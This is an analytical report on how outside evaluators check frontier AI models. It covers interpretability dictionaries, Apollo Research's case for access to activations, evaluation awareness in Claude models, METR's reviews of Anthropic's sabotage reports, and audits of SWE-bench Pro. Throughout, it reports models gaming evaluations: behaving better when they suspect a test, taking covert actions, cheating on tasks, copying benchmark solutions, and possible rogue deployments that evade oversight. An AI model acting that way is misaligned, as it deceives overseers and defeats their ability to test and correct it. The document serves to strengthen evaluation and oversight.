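Outsiders have already trained some replacements. Neuronpedia lists open cross-layer transcoders for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B, along with a training library from the nonprofit EleutherAI for people with limited computing power. An evaluator can also save money by starting from a released SAE and training it further, as Google DeepMind did for Gemma 3's chat models. The new SAE would keep some of the original's properties, so agreement between the two would be weak evidence that either is right.

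### What agreement between two dictionaries shows

An evaluator who trains a second SAE from scratch may find different features from those in the first. For *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same model with the same text in the same order, changing only the random seed, which sets the SAE's initial weights. They paired up the features of the two SAEs and counted a pair as shared if the directions were similar enough in both the encoder and the decoder.

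Paulo and Belrose found that two SAEs trained with different random seeds shared 42% of their features for the small model Pythia 160M, and 30% for Llama 3 8B, where the dictionary was larger. When they compared nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the features in each still appeared in none of the others. Many of these unshared features were easy to interpret, so being easy to interpret doesn't mean that another SAE would find the same feature. The overlap was higher for smaller dictionaries and for an older type of SAE, which may explain why *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust to the choice of seed.

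The overlap is low partly because different SAEs can describe the same structure in different ways. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that features which recur across seeds carry most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and predict the model's output. The unstable features mattered little individually, but together they reflected structure that other SAEs had also found and divided up differently. In three dimensions, for example, one SAE might use the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3) and (2/3, −1/3, 2/3). Both sets cover the whole space. But cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, never exceeds 0.67 between directions from different sets. Paulo and Belrose required at least 0.7, so by their measure the two SAEs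 would share no features.

If a feature appears in two SAEs trained with different seeds, it probably isn't an artifact of the seed. Gemma Scope 2 includes extra seeds for some of its SAEs, so outsiders can make this comparison without training anything. The match could still reflect an error from something else the SAEs share, such as their training text or the model that labelled their features. Comparison with an SAE trained on different text and labelled by another developer's model would rule out more of these errors.

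If a developer trains its SAEs from the same random seed, the seed can affect users' results without their knowledge. Other researchers had used Gemma Scope to match features between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2. Paulo and Belrose then learned from Google DeepMind's team that every SAE in the collection had started from the same seed, which may partly explain the matches. Users who had trained their own SAEs would have known which seeds they used.

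If two SAEs both lack a feature for deception, that is very weak evidence that the model has none. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs on an artificial problem with known features, and they recovered only 9% of them. At that rate, two SAEs would both miss a given feature about 83% of the time (0.91²), even if their misses were independent. SAEs may do better or worse on real models, but nobody has a list of those models' true features to check against.

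An evaluator who finds a suspicious feature can test it without trusting the SAE or the feature's label. If suppressing the feature makes a model score much higher on a test, the model had an ability that its first score didn't show. The higher score alone wouldn't prove deliberate sandbagging. When Taylor and colleagues added random noise to their models' weights, scores sometimes rose even on tasks where the models weren't underperforming. So the evaluator should also suppress some unrelated features and check whether the score rises as much.

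## Apollo Research's request for access to model internals

Suppressing a feature can show whether a model is hiding an ability. Developers use a similar method to find out whether a model behaves well only because it suspects it is being tested. Outside evaluators usually can't use either method on a closed model because they can't read or change its activations. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art*, a May 2026 policy post by Apollo Research, asks developers and governments to give outside evaluators this access. Apollo Research produced the post with the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which works on AI auditing.

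### Why good behaviour in a test may prove little

Apollo worries most about a model that can both deceive people and recognise when it is being tested. Such a model could behave well whenever it suspected a test and differently in real use. A tester who saw only its outputs would get transcripts as clean as those from an honest model.

Evaluation awareness has already limited what Apollo could learn from one of its tests. Anthropic gave Apollo early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 and 26 January 2026. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes the result from Anthropic's system card, the testing report published with the model. Apollo found no egregious misalignment, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo didn't expect to learn much about its alignment without substantial further experiments. Ivanov guesses that Apollo had no white-box access.

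*Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) points out that asking a model whether it is in a test may create the suspicion the question is supposed to measure, because the question itself mentions testing. Scanning transcripts for mentions of testing, as Souly and colleagues did for UK AISI, detects suspicion only when the model puts it into words.

### Editing o3's reasoning

The most direct evidence that a model's suspicion of being tested changes its behaviour comes from Apollo's joint project with OpenAI. The researchers edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 and measured how often the model then took covert actions, such as withholding relevant information. Apollo reports that the rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed reasoning about being tested, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted it. The two starting rates differ, presumably because researchers can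 remove such reasoning only from runs that contain it.

The two edits moved the rate in opposite directions, as we would expect if suspecting a test makes o3 behave better. The results would also fit if any extra reflection makes o3 behave better. An evaluator repeating the experiment should therefore also remove and insert reflections of similar length that are unrelated to tests.

For this experiment, the researchers only had to edit the text of o3's reasoning and let the model continue from there. Apollo is right that ordinary access doesn't allow this, but a developer could allow it without giving anyone access to activations or other model internals.

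A model that suspects it is being tested may also behave worse, as GPT-5.5's better behaviour in Ahlqvist and colleagues' more realistic audits suggests. An evaluator therefore can't assume that every model is worse than it appears in tests.

### What Anthropic found inside Mythos Preview

Apollo's main argument for access to activations is that models can suspect they are being tested without writing it down. It cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos Preview showed unstated awareness of being tested 6.5% of the time and stated awareness 0.8% of the time.

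Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview explains the method. An activation verbalizer, a model that describes activations in ordinary language, read Mythos's activations just before each of Mythos's turns in simulated audits. A grader then looked for descriptions that mentioned an evaluation. In one audit, a simulated user asked Mythos to buy weapons-grade uranium. Mythos refused and reasoned about nuclear proliferation without mentioning a test, but the verbalizer's description included "safety evaluation context with escalating user manipulation".

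Awareness was absent in 83.0% of turns, ambiguous in 9.4% and present in 7.6%. The online notes *Evaluation Awareness* transcribe a chart from the card that splits the 7.6% into 6.5% with only unstated awareness, 0.8% with only stated awareness and 0.3% with both. Mythos therefore mentioned a test in about 1.1% of turns, slightly more than Apollo's figure suggests.

Based on the same numbers, the verbalizer appears to miss a lot. Mythos openly mentioned a test in 1.1% of turns, and the verbalizer detected awareness in only about a quarter of those (0.3% of all turns). In some of the missed turns, the suspicion may have arisen after the verbalizer's reading. But if the verbalizer misses unstated suspicion as often, the true rate of unstated awareness could be several times 6.5%.

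The rate also depends on the unit counted. About 29% of conversation branches contained some unstated awareness of being tested. The verbalizer flagged such awareness in only seven of about 2,700 turns from real coding work inside Anthropic, so it doesn't flag it indiscriminately. Anthropic cautions that false alarms might be more common in real situations with higher stakes.

According to the notes *White-Box Interpretability*, the verbalizer is a retrained earlier version of Mythos Preview and may make things up. Because it is closely related to the target model whose activations it interprets, the two could share blind spots. Anthropic's other instrument, a probe, was noisy and only weakly correlated with the verbalizer.

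Apollo also cites a 16% figure from a newer Anthropic tool, without specifying the situations it covers. Anthropic's June 2026 system card reports that Mythos 5 still has significant evaluation awareness and does not always state it.

These rates do not show that suspicion changed the models' behaviour. Alignment scores were not obviously different in the scenarios where Mythos was most often silently suspicious. Anthropic had to change the activations to look for an effect on behaviour.

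### How probes and steering vectors work

Researchers can build both a probe and a steering vector from pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as whether they describe a test. They record the model's activations on each prompt and subtract the averages:

v = (average activations on test prompts) − (average activations on ordinary prompts)

If u is v scaled to length 1, a probe scores new activations x by how far they point in that direction, and steering pushes them the other way:

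score = x · u

x′ = x − c × u

Suppose a model has two activations, which average (5, 2) on test prompts and (1, 2) on ordinary ones. Then v is (4, 0) and u is (1, 0). New activations of (3, 4) get a score of 3, halfway between the scores of the two averages. Anthropic set c to 10% of the typical length of the activations in the model's middle layer. If that length is 5, c is 0.5, and steering changes (3, 4) to (2.5, 4), which lowers the score only from 3 to 2.5. Anthropic steered at every layer, though, so the effects could add up. Much stronger steering made the model's output degenerate.

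A closed model's ordinary interface returns text, so only the developer can read an internal activation x or replace it with x′. Outsiders can do this themselves only on open-weight models, such as those the released interpretability tools cover. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, including a researcher from Apollo, trained probes for evaluation awareness on Llama 3.3 70B. They found that existing deception tests, including Apollo's own, may look to a model more like tests than real use.

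Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 reports that only one of four awareness vectors had a marked effect. That vector, which contrasted undergoing testing with having a conversation, moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mostly cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions. In three other tests, including one for blackmail and one for research sabotage, misalignment stayed near zero. Vectors made from unrelated pairs, such as a train arriving and a train leaving, had much smaller effects on the audits, so the increase didn't come merely from disturbing the model.

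Anthropic offers two explanations. Opus 4.6 may help with misuse more readily in real use than in tests. Alternatively, considering whether it is being tested may be part of how the model recognises misuse. It would then do the same in real use, and the steered results would exaggerate the risk.

Steering had a similar effect on an early version of Mythos Preview, again mostly on cooperation with misuse. No transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. This is awkward for Apollo, whose main concern is deception, but steering may not have removed much of the model's suspicion that it was being tested. In Opus 4.6's blackmail test, steering almost eliminated stated awareness of being tested, but unstated awareness remained fairly high.

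That last measurement is uncertain. Anthropic took readings at 50 random tokens in each transcript and counted the transcript if any reading mentioned a test. If each reading had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, this method would count about 40% of transcripts with no suspicion. An outside evaluator could measure the false alarm rate if it had the activations, but without them it has to take the result as published.

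### Apollo's three requests

Apollo wants evaluators to receive at least the model's raw reasoning, its intermediate activations, versions with reduced safeguards, and the ability to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on data the evaluator chooses.

Apollo Research also wants steering endpoints, which are versions of the model that run with awareness suppressed. A developer that uses steering in its own safety tests would have to give evaluators an equivalent version.

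The remaining request is access parity. External evaluators should get access equivalent to what the developer's internal evaluation relied on, unless the developer can show that the evaluators don't need it or can do equally good work another way. This usefully puts the burden of proof on the developer. But parity alone would reward a developer for not studying its models' internals, because it would then have nothing to share. The minimum package prevents this by requiring a basic level of access regardless of what the developer does.

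Apollo would benefit from all three requests. It says it works with all frontier AI developers on tests before release, so wider access would make its services more valuable. Its claim that evaluators must assume that evaluation awareness "materially affects" every black-box result is also stronger than its evidence, since steering left several of Anthropic's results unchanged. But much of that evidence comes from Anthropic, which would have to grant the access and has nothing obvious to gain from arguing for it. *Evaluation Awareness*, from IAPS, a separate policy institute, also concludes that Apollo, METR and CAISI lack the time and access for rigorous testing.

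### Levels of access under the EU Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. According to Apollo, the Code requires rigorous evaluations that minimise the risk of a model deceiving its testers, and it lists activations among the things a developer's own evaluators may need. It calls for "appropriate" access for external evaluators but doesn't define the term.

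*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access and matches them to standards named in the Code. The table adds the parts of Apollo's requests that belong at each level.

| Level | Model access it adds | Matching standard in the Code | What Apollo asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Outputs, raw reasoning, checkpoints, versions with reduced safeguards | Best practice | Raw reasoning and reduced safeguards |
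| AL2 | Fine-tuning, control over sampling, token probabilities | State of the art | Fine-tuning |
| AL3 | Full access to activations, including the ability to change them | More innovative than the state of the art | Activations and steering |

Apollo's minimum package therefore includes a kind of access that Charnock and colleagues had placed beyond the state of the art four months earlier, partly because no external evaluator had yet tried white-box access on a closed model. Apollo wants official guidelines to clarify what counts as state-of-the-art access, and presumably wants them to include activations. If they did, regulators could expect developers to provide access that is still experimental.

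The boundary is less firm than the table suggests. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) uses the same three levels but puts partial access to selected activations at AL2. A probe for evaluation awareness may need activations from only one layer, so a developer could provide those without granting full white-box access.

Evaluators would also need time to use the access. Charnock and colleagues say that the Code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but that external evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. They think white-box work would usually need more than 20 days.

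### Trusting a developer's steering endpoint

A steering endpoint is the easiest of these for a developer to provide because it returns only text, but this also means the evaluator can't see whether the steering works. The developer chooses the prompt pairs, layers and strength. Three of Anthropic's four vectors for Opus 4.6 had little effect, and an evaluator given one of those three could wrongly conclude that awareness didn't matter.

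Even a fairly good steering endpoint can lead an evaluator to underestimate sabotage. Suppose a model sabotages 2% of tasks when it suspects a test and 20% when it doesn't. In ordinary tests it is suspicious in 90% of runs, so the evaluator sees sabotage in 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8% of them. Steering reduces suspicion to 60% of runs, and the observed rate rises to 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 20% = 9.2%. If the evaluator believes that steering removed all suspicion, it will report 9.2% as the rate for an unsuspecting model, which is less than half the true rate of 20%.

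An evaluator who could measure suspicion in both conditions could work out the true rate. With a for the sabotage rate under suspicion and b for the rate without it, the two results give

0.9a + 0.1b = 3.8%

0.6a + 0.4b = 9.2%

and the solution is a = 2% and b = 20%. This assumes that steering changes nothing except suspicion. It also requires a way to detect unstated suspicion that doesn't come from the endpoint's designer, so evaluators need activations partly in order to check the endpoint.

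They could also test the endpoint on a model with a known habit. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, Hua and colleagues (2026) trained a model to add type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, more often in tests than in real use. Steering made it behave in tests as it would in real use, even though they had built the vector from the model as it was before this training. An evaluator with fine-tuning access could secretly plant such a habit and ask the developer to apply its usual vector. If the habit persisted, the endpoint would have failed the test. A pass would be weaker evidence than a failure, because a planted habit may be easier to suppress than a suspicion of being tested that a model developed in ordinary training.

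### Raw activations, evaluators' own probes and secure hardware

With raw activations, an evaluator could build its own probes and check the developer's. Developers' main objections concern trade secrets and theft. Hurel and colleagues, whose work for the British defence think tank RUSI was supported by Google, list seven security risks of outside access, including model theft, reconstruction of a model's capabilities, and stolen credentials. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators who see activations and gradients (which show how to adjust the weights) might be able to recover some of a model's parameters. Evaluators who work for several companies could also accidentally carry know-how from one to another.

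These risks depend heavily on how much the evaluator receives. If a model has 10,000 activations per token at one layer, a probe trained on 1,000 prompts needs 10 million numbers, or about 20 megabytes. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters take up about 2 terabytes, 100,000 times as much. The activations would still reveal the layer's width, which developers may consider secret, but they would be of very little use for stealing the model.

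The developer could train and run the probe on its own servers, using prompt pairs written by the evaluator, and return only the scores, so that it releases no activations. The evaluator would control what the probe is trained to detect but would have to trust the developer to run it correctly, which it could check by including prompts with obvious answers. The evaluator would also need to test whether the probe detects suspicion or merely test-like wording, perhaps by having it run on logs of real work by the evaluator's staff.

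Secure hardware could reduce the remaining need for trust. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes running the model with confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in memory while a processor works on it. Evaluators would take measurements through a standard interface without seeing the weights, and a controlled exit would limit what information could leave. The hardware can also prove cryptographically which software it is running, which would help evaluators confirm that they had received the right model.

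According to the proposal, the underlying hardware is ready, but nobody has yet built or tested the part designed for evaluations. Whoever designs the interface would decide what evaluators can measure. If it offered only the developer's steering vectors, evaluators would still depend on the developer's tools, although the machines would be more secure.

Apollo accepts that the security concerns are serious. Its *All Science Papers* summarises an earlier paper suggesting that evaluators could run algorithms on a model's internals without being able to copy those internals. Until secure hardware is ready, a probe that the evaluator designs and the developer runs seems the best compromise for measuring awareness. It requires little of the developer and gives the evaluator another way to check results from the steering endpoint.

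### What OpenAI agreed to in November

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements for in-house assessments by Apollo, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. Six Apollo researchers will spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* lists what Apollo will get, including code, datasets, training results with available reasoning, and query access to intermediate checkpoints. The list doesn't include activations or steering, though it may be incomplete.

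OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible or because of security risks or intellectual property, but has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises these exceptions and OpenAI's control over which staff Apollo can speak to. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, but says they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

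Goodfire's agreement does cover model internals. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire's researchers will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and will also publish what they find. This makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that outsiders can never safely see a closed model's internals. If OpenAI refuses Apollo the same access, it should have to explain why Apollo would be a greater security risk than Goodfire.

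## Third-party reviews that start from the developer's own results

OpenAI produced much of the material that Apollo will study there. An evaluator who works from such material is checking the developer's findings rather than running a test. METR has done this several times with reports that Anthropic wrote about the risks of its own models.

### Producing facts and analysing them

In his notes on third-party risk assessment, Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, separates generating facts, such as how often a model cheats, from analysing whether those facts and other evidence support a claim of low risk. He thinks the two jobs need very different skills, and finds it odd that widely cited papers, including Brundage and colleagues' *Frontier AI Auditing*, conflate them. He also suspects that when AI risks are greatest, outsiders should produce only a small share of the relevant facts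 and developers should report the rest.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading developers, sorts outside assessments by purpose. Confirmation means checking the developer's existing work by rerunning its tests, reviewing their design, or examining the whole argument from results to conclusion. Robustness means testing the developer's claims with methods the evaluator chose. Supplementation means providing expertise or staff the developer lacks.

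Rerunning a developer's test and reviewing its design catch different errors. Suppose a developer uses a test of general microbiology to measure the ability to make a biological weapon. An evaluator who reruns the test will get the same misleading score. A reviewer who studies the design may spot the problem, but will probably miss a bug in the scoring code that a rerun could expose. Neither is likely to find a bad result that the developer never wrote up.

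Shlegeris also asks whether a conclusion depends on facts that the published report leaves out. He calls this evidence-laundering, though he doesn't mean it as a criticism. METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports are an example, because some of the evidence is confidential and readers have to trust METR's judgement of it.

### METR's first review of an Anthropic sabotage report

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) concluded that Anthropic's deployed models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Its main claims were that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable at highly complex tasks, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed stable across conversations.

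In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the sabotage risk was low. METR had already measured the time horizons of several Claude models, but almost all its other evidence came from Anthropic. It read the unredacted report, a review by an internal Anthropic team, sample data from alignment tests, and the evidence Anthropic had used to conclude that Opus 4 was below one of its autonomy thresholds.

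METR relied on Anthropic's word for some important points. It asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, for instance that nobody had trained the model to silently reduce a dangerous ability. Anthropic answered, but METR can't publish the answers. METR also arranged to interview employees who hadn't seen the answers. By publication it had interviewed only one, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. If one relevant employee in five had known of an error, a single interview would have had an 80% chance of missing it. METR also couldn't verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more effective computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model, although these estimates helped to rule out a dramatic jump in ability.

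One of METR's questions led Anthropic to revise parts of its report. Anthropic had first answered that training put negligible pressure on the model's reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model that loses reward for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure may not have been negligible.

METR's main disagreement with Anthropic was about the same issue. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 would struggle to deceive people without writing out a plan. METR replied that training could make some misaligned behaviour almost instinctive, and could teach a model to recognise a test without writing out any reasoning. If so, innocent-looking reasoning would be weak evidence of good intentions. METR's published review lists three significant issues and nine minor ones, down from six and 17 in an earlier draft,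 partly because Anthropic had fixed some of the problems.

Anthropic redacted details about training, data filtering, internal research and differences between its models. METR saw the redacted passages and judged the redactions reasonable. Only the redactions about computing power and the differences between Opus 4 and 4.1 mattered to its assessment.

### The review of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic wrote a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and METR asked more than two dozen follow-up questions about it. METR again agreed, in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), that the risk was very low but not negligible. But it was uncertain about one of Anthropic's main claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's alignment tests.

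This time some of METR's own findings counted against Anthropic's argument. While measuring time horizons, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5. METR warns that this comparison isn't rigorous because it ran and checked the two models differently. On another set of long programming tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs. Anthropic's alignment tests had missed some low-severity misbehaviour, so METR thought the tests might have missed other kinds too.

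METR also doubted some of Anthropic's simulated tests because Opus 4.6 could probably tell they were artificial. In some of them, Opus 4.6 had to monitor another copy of itself, and Claude Opus 4.5 did most of the grading. METR recommended that Anthropic use several different language models for important reviews, ideally with people checking the verdicts.

METR dropped or softened several objections because of what Anthropic told it privately. For example, Anthropic's scan for incentives to seek power had failed on 4% of its training environments, but METR worried less about this once it learned that people had done a basic check of those. Anthropic also admitted that one experiment had methodological problems and had probably overstated Opus 4.6's ability to do suspicious side tasks unnoticed. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect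 undetected problems in the report's other experiments.

Anthropic redacted five passages, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR thought all five redactions were justified, although it said Anthropic could have published some information from one of them with little downside. When Anthropic checked the review, METR reworded one minor objection to reveal less about Opus 4.6's training. Anthropic also had the right to veto the whole review. People would probably have noticed a veto, because Anthropic had let METR say publicly that a review was under way, but METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions.

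### How a missing survey answer became a no

Anthropic's main evidence that Opus 4.6 couldn't do its researchers' jobs was a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic asked them whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffold and tools. Three first answered that this was likely, and two that it was already possible. After contacting those five, Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher in that time.

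METR's March review stated that all five had changed their answers to no. When METR later reviewed another Anthropic report, on the risk that models could automate research, it received more detail about the survey and learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR (2026) reported on 8 May that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. METR had noticed in March that it lacked a detailed description of the follow-up conversations, but it still repeated Anthropic's mistake.

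The survey had bigger problems. The most sceptical answer available was that the model had a less than 50% chance of meeting the threshold. All 16 employees could have put the chance at 40%, and Anthropic would still have reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold. Anthropic also introduced the survey to staff as one of its main inputs for ruling a higher risk level in or out, and one table was about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording could have nudged people towards reassuring answers.

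METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the risk was very low but that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to show this. METR relied instead on its own evaluations and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 had automated a dangerous field of science. The lack of reports is fairly good evidence about ability, because people who had automated a scientific field would have strong reasons to announce it. In its March review, METR also took some reassurance about sabotage from weeks of public use without major incidents. That evidence is weaker, because sabotage that went unnoticed would not be reported.

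Anthropic's section on automated research had no marked redactions, but it relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic hadn't published. METR saw some of this evidence but did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

### What METR added in the Frontier Risk Report

METR both produced and analysed evidence for its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised METR on the agreements, says METR had technical access to models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, and reviewed non-public information about the models' abilities, their alignment and the companies' control measures. METR says it had access to the companies' most capable internal models and to information about how they used AI internally. It concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, in which a group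 of agents runs autonomously without people knowing.

METR could test the models' abilities itself, but an outsider mostly has to learn from a company how its staff use agents and what controls they apply. Whether an agent could start a rogue deployment also depends on these facts, so METR's conclusion relies partly on what the companies chose to disclose.

METR could decide for itself which questions mattered because it wasn't responding to a developer's argument. This removes one source of bias, since a reviewer who follows such an argument may never think about a risk the developer left out.

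METR prepared a private report for each company. In the public report, it avoided attributing private information to particular companies, and Shlegeris says it deliberately made the companies very hard to compare. He thinks comparisons would make developers less willing to share information. But readers may not know whether a problem exists at one company or all four, so they have little basis for crediting careful companies or blaming careless ones.

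### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro

Outsiders can check a developer's claims much more easily when the evidence is public. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in July, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Some have hidden tests that reject correct solutions or accept incomplete ones, and others have incomplete or misleading instructions.

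OpenAI may have had a reason to dislike the benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 31 points on SWE-bench Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on the other tests in a ranking by the analytics firm Artificial Analysis. When the firm replaced SWE-bench Pro in June, Codex rose from 65 to 76 overall and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8. But Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark before OpenAI published its audit, and for a different reason: some models had been copying solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

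OpenAI's audit began with an automated filter that flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Agents based on Codex investigated these, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 to be broken. In a separate review, five software engineers examined each of the 286 tasks, and 249 were found to be broken. Both reviews would miss any broken tasks among the 445 that the filter did not flag. If 10% of those were broken, adding them to the engineers' count would raise the share of broken tasks from 34% to about 40%.

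Two later studies examined all 731 tasks. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol read each task's instructions and tests, and flagged a task if both models judged that the tests would reject some correct solutions. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger effort by Scale AI, which created the benchmark, and Reflection AI, another AI company. The two companies used automated audits and 23 engineers to identify tasks to repair or remove.

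| Check | Tasks examined closely | What it counted | Share of all 731 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and researcher | 286 chosen by a filter | Broken tasks | 27.4% |
| OpenAI's engineers | The same 286 | Broken tasks | 34.1% |
| Aggarwal and Hu | All 731 | Tests that reject some correct solutions | 35% |
| Dan and colleagues | All 731 | Tasks repaired or removed | 66% |

The 66% figure counts every changed task, including some that weren't broken in OpenAI's sense. Over half of the changed tasks had problems in the grading software or test environment, and some edits fixed no defect. The three categories closest to OpenAI's (unstated requirements, contradictory instructions and insufficient tests) cover 190 tasks, or 26%. Scale had an interest in defending its own benchmark, so this result is good support for OpenAI's estimate.

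Aggarwal and Hu's support is less independent than it looks, because they validated their graders partly on known faulty tasks from an earlier repair project that had drawn on OpenAI's audit, among other sources. The graders caught 78% of the faulty SWE-bench Pro tasks in the final validation set. They wrongly flagged 4% of good tasks, a rate the researchers could measure only on SWE-bench Verified.

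Similar percentages also don't show that the audits flagged the same tasks. If two audits each flagged 30% of tasks at random, their flags would overlap on only 9% of tasks. Someone would need to compare the lists of flagged tasks to confirm OpenAI's verdicts on particular ones.

Dan and colleagues also found that one frontier model had copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, a problem that OpenAI's four main categories don't cover. Only 237 of those successes held up when GitHub was blocked. Copying had made models look better than they were, the opposite of the effect of faulty tasks. On the repaired benchmark, without internet access, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of tasks and GPT-6 Astra 96.9%, so the repairs didn't put OpenAI in the lead.

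### Evidence that the reviewer never sees

The main risk of starting from a developer's results is that the developer chooses which evidence to share. Even a reviewer that can find errors in that evidence can't weigh what the developer left out.

Suppose a developer runs 20 sabotage tests, its model fails four, and the developer gives a reviewer ten of the 16 passes. All ten tests may be well designed and have correct results, so even an expert reviewer will find nothing wrong. Choosing the sample would have helped this reviewer far more than extra expertise, because ten tests picked at random from the 20 would have had only about a 4% chance of including no failures.

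A developer can select unrepresentative results without intending to mislead. OpenAI's earlier audit of SWE-bench Verified examined 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't consistently solve, and Aggarwal and Hu report that at least 59.4% of these had tests that rejected correct solutions. Examining failures is a sensible way to find overly strict tests, but it overstates how common they are and is poorly suited to finding lenient tests, which o3 would usually pass. When Aggarwal and Hu checked all 500 tasks, they flagged 23%. In METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's first search for transcripts similarly missed most of the relevant activity.

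A reviewer can reduce the problem by asking for a list of every test the developer ran, including abandoned ones, and then choosing which records to read. In 2025, METR recommended that Anthropic put more effort into recording incidents and share the records with reviewers. A company's report that it found no concerning incidents is much more convincing if the company looked for them systematically.

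If a developer refuses to share something, the reviewer has to decide how to treat the missing information. Shlegeris points out that a reviewer who makes its best guess rewards developers for hiding unusually bad results. But assuming the worst can make the reviewer less credible. AI Lab Watch, a project that rated AI companies, initially gave Google a poor security score because Google had disclosed little, and some Google DeepMind staff trusted the ratings less as a result. A reviewer could avoid some of this trouble by publishing two conclusions, one based on its best guess and one based only on the evidence it saw.

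### When a review reveals more than a small test

Despite these problems, expert criticism of a developer's full argument can reveal more than a small independent test. If METR had instead run its own sabotage test 100 times in 2025 and found no sabotage, it could have been about 95% confident that the model sabotaged fewer than 3% of such tasks. But it wouldn't have learned that training may have put pressure on the model's reasoning, which affects how much to trust a whole set of alignment tests. METR learned this by asking about how Anthropic had trained the model.

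Such a review works only if the reviewer can see the underlying records, ask further questions and publish its disagreements. With only Anthropic's published summary, METR could have criticised the size of the employee survey but would probably not have found the missing answer.

The developer's argument also has to be specific enough that evidence could show it to be wrong. METR complained that Anthropic never gave even a rough idea of how much misaligned behaviour, or what kind, would be evidence of dangerous goals. Without such a standard, a developer can describe almost any result as consistent with low risk, and a reviewer can object only that the argument is vague.

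A review is also more useful when the reviewer has its own evidence. METR's evaluations helped it accept a conclusion about automated research that Anthropic's evidence didn't establish, and METR's counts of cheating gave it reason to doubt Anthropic's alignment tests. An evaluator with a small testing budget should therefore review the developer's argument first, then test the step that looks weakest and matters most.

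### Model reports under the EU Code of Practice

European regulators also start from developers' own results. A developer that signs the EU Code of Practice agrees to give the European Commission's AI Office a safety and security report on each of its models that could pose systemic risks. The developer has to explain why it considers the risks acceptable and describe foreseeable conditions in which that justification would no longer hold. The second requirement addresses METR's complaint about vagueness by giving regulators specific conditions to check.

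The developer must also attach any available reports from external evaluators. If no external evaluator tested the model, the developer must justify this. In some cases, regulators can therefore rely on a developer's own results without an outside test, although the AI Act lets the Commission demand more documents and evaluate a model itself.

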